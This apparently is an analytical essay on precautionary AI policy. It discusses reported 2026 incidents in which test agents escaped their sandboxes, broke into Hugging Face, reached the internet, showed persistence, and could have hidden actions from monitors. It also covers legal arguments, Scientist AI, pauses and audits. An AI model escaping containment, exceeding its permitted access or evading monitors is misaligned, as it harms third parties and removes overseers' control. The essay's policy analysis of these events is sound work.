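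| Isolation | Removed the shared software service from the test environment and required stronger barriers around each agent | Automated attacks on its own systems to find weak points |
| Monitoring | Extended automated checks of models' reasoning to the training and testing of frontier models | Covering every task in which a model can use tools |
| Response | Connected serious alerts to staff who are on call day and night | Tools to stop tests across the whole company, and rules on which behaviour requires escalation |

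OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its checks for that kind of behaviour. The checks should therefore do well on the incident itself, but may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen yet.

The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate its main findings. METR's investigation did not cover the repairs, so it provides no independent evidence that they work.

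Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found suspicious records, and later told the organisations concerned. In its July report, it promised closer monitoring of tests, stricter checks on outside suppliers and more training against the kind of persistence Mythos 5 had shown. It was also discussing an independent review with METR. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, reports that by September Anthropic had temporarily halted training, strengthened its security and reorganised some of its work. The entry does not show how well the new arrangements work.

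According to the reports, OpenAI blocked the particular weaknesses its agents had used after the outage in early July and restarted the tests, but the agents found another way out within about a day. The later measures are more promising because they include several independent barriers in case any one of them fails. Outside testers could check whether these barriers hold by trying to break them.

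## Precautionary arguments about AI policy

The incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage, so anyone who wants to restrict AI still has to argue mainly from what more capable systems might do. Some supporters of precaution say governments have a legal duty to act, and others say developers could build a safer kind of AI first. Critics reply that restrictions would cost too much, or that nobody knows enough about the danger to justify them.

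### A legal duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires governments to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many experts think AI could cause human extinction, although scientists disagree about whether the threat is real.
2. International law contains a precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state that fails to act against serious or irreversible harm.
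3. The principle covers dangerous technologies as well as damage to the environment.
4. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies.
5. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

The precautionary principle's status in international law is unsettled. Many environmental treaties contain it, but in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel noted that no international court had yet recognised it as general law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making it binding on all states. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that it still applied only to the environment.

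The argument from the right to life has more recent support. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee stated that countries must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. It later considered a threat from rising seas that was 10 to 15 years away. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a person. However, the committee has explicitly endorsed precaution only for environmental dangers, and the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" in cases about whether the police should have protected particular people. Extending these rulings to AI is a reasonable proposal for developing the law, but it is not yet clear that courts would accept it.

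Druzin and colleagues also describe a weaker reading, in which precaution permits regulation but doesn't require it. This reading is easier to defend. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. A country accused of breaking trade rules by restricting AI could use the same reasoning in its defense.

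Their most demanding proposal is that no company should sell an AI product until people fully understand its possible harms, including any threat to human existence. They acknowledge that shifting the burden of proof in this way does not have enough international support. Like the Wingspread rule, the proposal would require companies to rule out unforeseen harms, which nobody can do. A rule about sales would also not have prevented the 2026 breaches, which happened during the companies' own tests.

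### Building AI that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the precautionary principle to argue that people should not experiment in potentially catastrophic ways, and that developers should work on AI systems that are not agents. Bengio and colleagues are mainly worried about AI agents because they might learn goals that their developers did not intend. Almost any goal could give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. Nobody can rule out an irreversible loss of control or say how likely it is.

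"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. It would have no goals to pursue in the world. To stop its forecasts from influencing events, people could ask it about an imagined world in which it did not exist. For example, its prediction of an election result could then not sway the voters it described.

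The argument relies heavily on the claim that Scientist AI could provide many of the benefits of agents, including faster medical research. If so, people would give up little by delaying agents, which is one of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin. But Bengio and colleagues describe only a research plan. If Scientist AI turned out to be much less useful, people would give up far more by delaying agents.

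People could also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and having a program carry out the answer. Bengio and colleagues' precautions against agency that emerges by accident would not stop someone who wanted an agent. They expect that companies may build agents anyway, and suggest using Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates the harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

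Such a guardrail needs a threshold, which raises the same difficulty as ignoring *de minimis* risks. If it allowed any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, and 100 agents each took 10,000 actions just below that limit, the chance of serious harm would be about 63 per cent. The guardrail would therefore have to limit the agents' total risk as well as the risk of each action. It might detect dangers that people had missed, but only if its theories covered them.

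### The case against strong precaution

In 2019, when AI systems could do far less, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warned against applying the precautionary principle to AI. In passages that Druzin and colleagues quote, they predicted that it would limit innovation and discourage people from using AI, harming growth and social progress. They thought that policies were often based on exaggerated fears or ignored what existing rules could do, but they did not oppose all regulation.

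The legal scholar John McGinnis later made a similar argument about extinction in particular. He holds that AI's benefits are certain and large, but that experts do not agree that any existential danger exists. He thinks regulators should wait because they will know more in the future.

Delay does harm people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. But delay can still be worthwhile. Suppose a year's delay would forgo 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would destroy 1,000. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. McGinnis has to assume a smaller reduction, and the lack of agreement among experts does not show that the reduction would be smaller.

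Druzin and colleagues argue that critics of precaution often misuse Sunstein's work, since he accepts a wide margin of safety against catastrophes of unknown probability. They add that the Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a chosen level of safety. On their reading, it does not require a measure's benefits to exceed its costs. This is a fair reading of Rio, but it leaves governments to decide how much safety they want.

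In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI lack adequate support. They argued that there is no record of similar events and no theory from which to calculate the chance, and that forecasters' judgements are too unreliable to guide policy. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) recommends resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and repair damage.

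Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of fraudulent emails to show why defences often belong outside the AI system. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, but an email provider can filter out the fraud. They also think that allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI would make society more fragile, because a failure at one company could affect everyone.

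Their criticism of the probabilities applies to low estimates as much as to high ones, so it does not show that the danger is small enough to ignore. Rules such as Gardiner's are meant for cases where nobody has a usable probability. Resilience also takes time to build, and they expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough to allow for that.

The breach of Hugging Face partly supports both sides. Hugging Face discovered and announced the attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, so the victim's defences worked better than the developer's controls. But the agents were still in testing, and slow adoption across the economy does not protect against systems that do harm before anyone adopts them.

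### Waiting for evidence or requiring it

McGinnis's advice to wait assumes that evidence will arrive by itself. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that policy needs evidence, but warn that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that people used similar demands for evidence to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. They would make the search for evidence the first aim of regulation. They propose 15 goals for such rules, and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could do substantially more.

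AI developers hold much of the evidence about the risks of their systems. In 1995, Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, wrote about French nuclear tests that it was logical for the party creating a possible danger to bear the burden of proof, since it may have most of the information. This reasoning supports making AI companies investigate and disclose risks, without requiring them to prove that their products are completely safe.

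Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in an AI company's systems if they have access. In a 2026 review, METR and Redwood Research found several in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Waiting for harm to occur in public would not have been a safe way to find this weakness.

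Compulsory disclosure can also produce poor evidence. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports audits but doubts that a law could specify a risk report that is hard for a reluctant company to manipulate. He claims Anthropic has written one safety framework for a California law and another that it treats as the real one. He also thinks companies have given outside evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

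Even with good evidence, a government still has to decide when to act. A test might show that a model can break into well-defended computers, but it can't show how likely the model is to help end civilisation. Regulators could reduce later disputes by stating in advance which test results would stop a training run or a release.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, explained why regulators so often seem to act too early or too late. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

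Supporters of early regulation emphasise that later change will be hard. AI companies are becoming more entrenched. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026. Many more investors now stand to lose money if governments restrict its work. Druzin and colleagues quote a diplomat from Vanuatu who told climate negotiators in 1991, about waiting for conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

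Opponents of early regulation emphasise how little regulators know. Amodei makes a version of this argument about the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. He thinks a pause made little sense then because AI models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently for long. Using them to study the dangers of later systems would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now wants to slow down because current models are capable enough for this research.

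Amodei is probably right about many of the experiments, but people could have done other useful work in 2023, such as training inspectors or developing ways to check whether a rival had stopped. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that the world still lacks tools for such checks and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. Companies had less to lose from accepting these tools in 2023.

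Collingridge himself recommended keeping technologies flexible, introducing them in small steps and learning quickly from minor mistakes. This approach suits an AI product that a company can withdraw much better than a system that might permanently escape human control, because people might not survive their first mistake with such a system. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether people could recover from a serious mistake with advanced AI and try again.

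### Five responses

Governments and companies have options besides banning AI or leaving it alone. In a halt, all developers stop building more capable models. In a conditional pause, a developer stops until it meets a stated standard. Staged release means giving a new model to a few users first, or waiting before using it more widely. Mandatory audits require outside experts to check a developer's models and safety practices. General resilience means preparing society for many kinds of damage.

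| Response | Main cost | How easily people can reverse it | Dangers it addresses | Help against unforeseen dangers | Risks it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | All benefits from more capable AI during the halt | Easy to lift, but lost time is gone | Any danger from more capable models, but not from existing ones | Strong while everyone complies | Secret work; a less careful rival takes the lead; a rush when the halt ends |
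| Conditional pause | Weeks or months of progress | Ends when the developer meets the standard | Weaknesses that the standard covers | Some, if staff use the time to look for unknown flaws | Rivals catch up; the developer judges itself leniently |
| Staged release | Later income for developers and later access for users | Easy, unless others have copied the model | Misuse and accidents after release | Some, if harm appears early and stays small | Powerful models stay in use inside companies while outsiders know little about them |
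| Mandatory audits | Staff time, fees and exposure of trade secrets | Slow, if it needs a change in the law | Dangers that auditors know how to test for | Some, if auditors can explore freely | False confidence; reports that companies write to satisfy auditors |
| General resilience | Continuing public and private spending | Easy, and often useful anyway | Damage that society can survive and repair | Good for damage of familiar kinds, whatever the cause | Attackers may use defensive tools; developers may take more risks |

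Halting AI development protects against the widest range of dangers because it does not require knowing what they are. The protection ends when the halt does, so people have to use the time to develop better safeguards. Building resilience also does not require identifying the dangers first, but it does little against extinction. A government could fund resilience and require audits at the same time.

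Staged release is a form of Grant and Quiggin's fallback and has the same limits as a pilot project. It would not have prevented the breaches of 2026, and neither would a rule about sales. Delaying a company's internal use of new models addresses a different danger, that AI will design its own successors faster than people can check them.

Anthropic has adopted a delay of this kind. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones, and it wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. If AI could one day build its own successor in a week, there could be 52 generations in a year without a waiting period, about 17 with a 14-day wait, and fewer than four with a 90-day wait. The rule would therefore slow AI most when AI was improving fastest. But a company could keep using its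 older models during the wait, and Anthropic exempts safety research and decides for itself what counts as safety research.

### Would a rival take the lead?

The most common objection to a halt is that a less careful developer would carry on. Amodei gives this as a reason to slow AI development rather than stop it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's benefits and his belief that developers can build it safely.

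ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow closely behind. Following closely lets Chinese companies, for instance, train their models on the outputs of American ones and copy methods already tested by others. If American companies held back new models for six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait longer for models to learn from.

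Limits on computing power might reduce the United States' lead in AI less than people expect, because each step forward requires several times as much computing power as the one before. If each step took ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computing power would fall behind by only about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate AI without losing its lead. That conclusion depends on uncertain estimates and on American companies being able to protect their models from theft.

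In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

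ChinaTalk's estimates and Lifland's argument are compatible, because a lead of months may be enough for a short slowdown but not for one that lasts many years. The case for a long halt therefore depends on an agreement that each side can check, using the kind of tools the 1,171 employees asked for. The blogger thezvi asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if everyone joined. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his confidence in safe development, would still apply, but it is unclear whether he thinks they would be enough to oppose such a pause.

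### What companies and governments decided in 2026

The main decisions of 2026 combined evidence from past incidents with fear of worse ones to different degrees.

| Decision | What had already happened | What people feared |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' request for tools to slow AI (July) | Their statement cites no incident | AI research that accelerates beyond human control |
| The EU's enforcement powers (August) | The law predates the incidents | Serious harm from the most capable models |
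| OpenAI's slowdown in training (August) | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | More harmful escapes |
| Amodei's call for a slower pace (September) | Agents had broken into Hugging Face | A more capable group of agents; AI that improves itself |
| OpenAI's 11-day pause (September) | A research model had reached the internet | More harmful escapes |
| White House accord (September) | Companies had disclosed several breaches | Dangers from future superintelligent systems |
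| Anthropic's delay in training (November) | No incident, according to the company | Theft of its next model, or a model with harmful aims |

OpenAI's decisions rested most directly on observed events. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after the escape. The company paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Neither event did great harm, so even these pauses were precautions against something worse, but the escapes had shown one way it could happen.

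The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped from their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked. This is good evidence that a short pause can uncover unforeseen weaknesses if the company plans how to use it. It is weaker evidence that the repairs were sufficient. When METR and Redwood published their own findings on 22 October, they had not verified OpenAI's repairs of the weaknesses they had found.

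Amodei's September essay relied on both kinds of reason. He thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have caused a catastrophe if they had been more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might take over enough computers to do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The breach is evidence of how such agents might behave, but he extrapolated the timing and scale of the damage. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four largest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

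On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Companies joined voluntarily and no court can enforce the accord, so it depends on their willingness to accept inconvenient findings.

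Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, test models and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can demand safeguards before any disaster occurs if there is a serious and well-supported concern about a large-scale risk. But these powers, like the Code of Practice, may not cover a prototype that a company uses only internally.

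Anthropic halted some of its training in the summer after finding incidents of its own, but the delay it announced on 30 November was the clearest case of a company acting on possible harm alone. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the company postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its aims match what its developers intend. Leading American companies are often a few months apart, and a six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

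The delay was real but partial. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued, while dozens of engineers moved from improving models' abilities to working on safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original timetable and cannot check the new one. Anthropic also released new models on 9 November, ten days before it went public. But the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risks.

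Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough, and in his November essay he proposes principles for a federal law. According to UA.News, companies would have to assess risks before training each new model, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and a regulator could block a release. Assessments before internal use would cover the stage at which the 2026 breaches occurred. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems may surpass human intelligence.

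Anthropic plans to extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its security by January. It has not let outsiders decide whether its work meets the standard, and in a conditional pause that decision matters more than the pause's planned length. A company that wants to resume has a strong reason to judge its own work good enough, so the pause would be much more credible if an outside evaluator could block the company from resuming.
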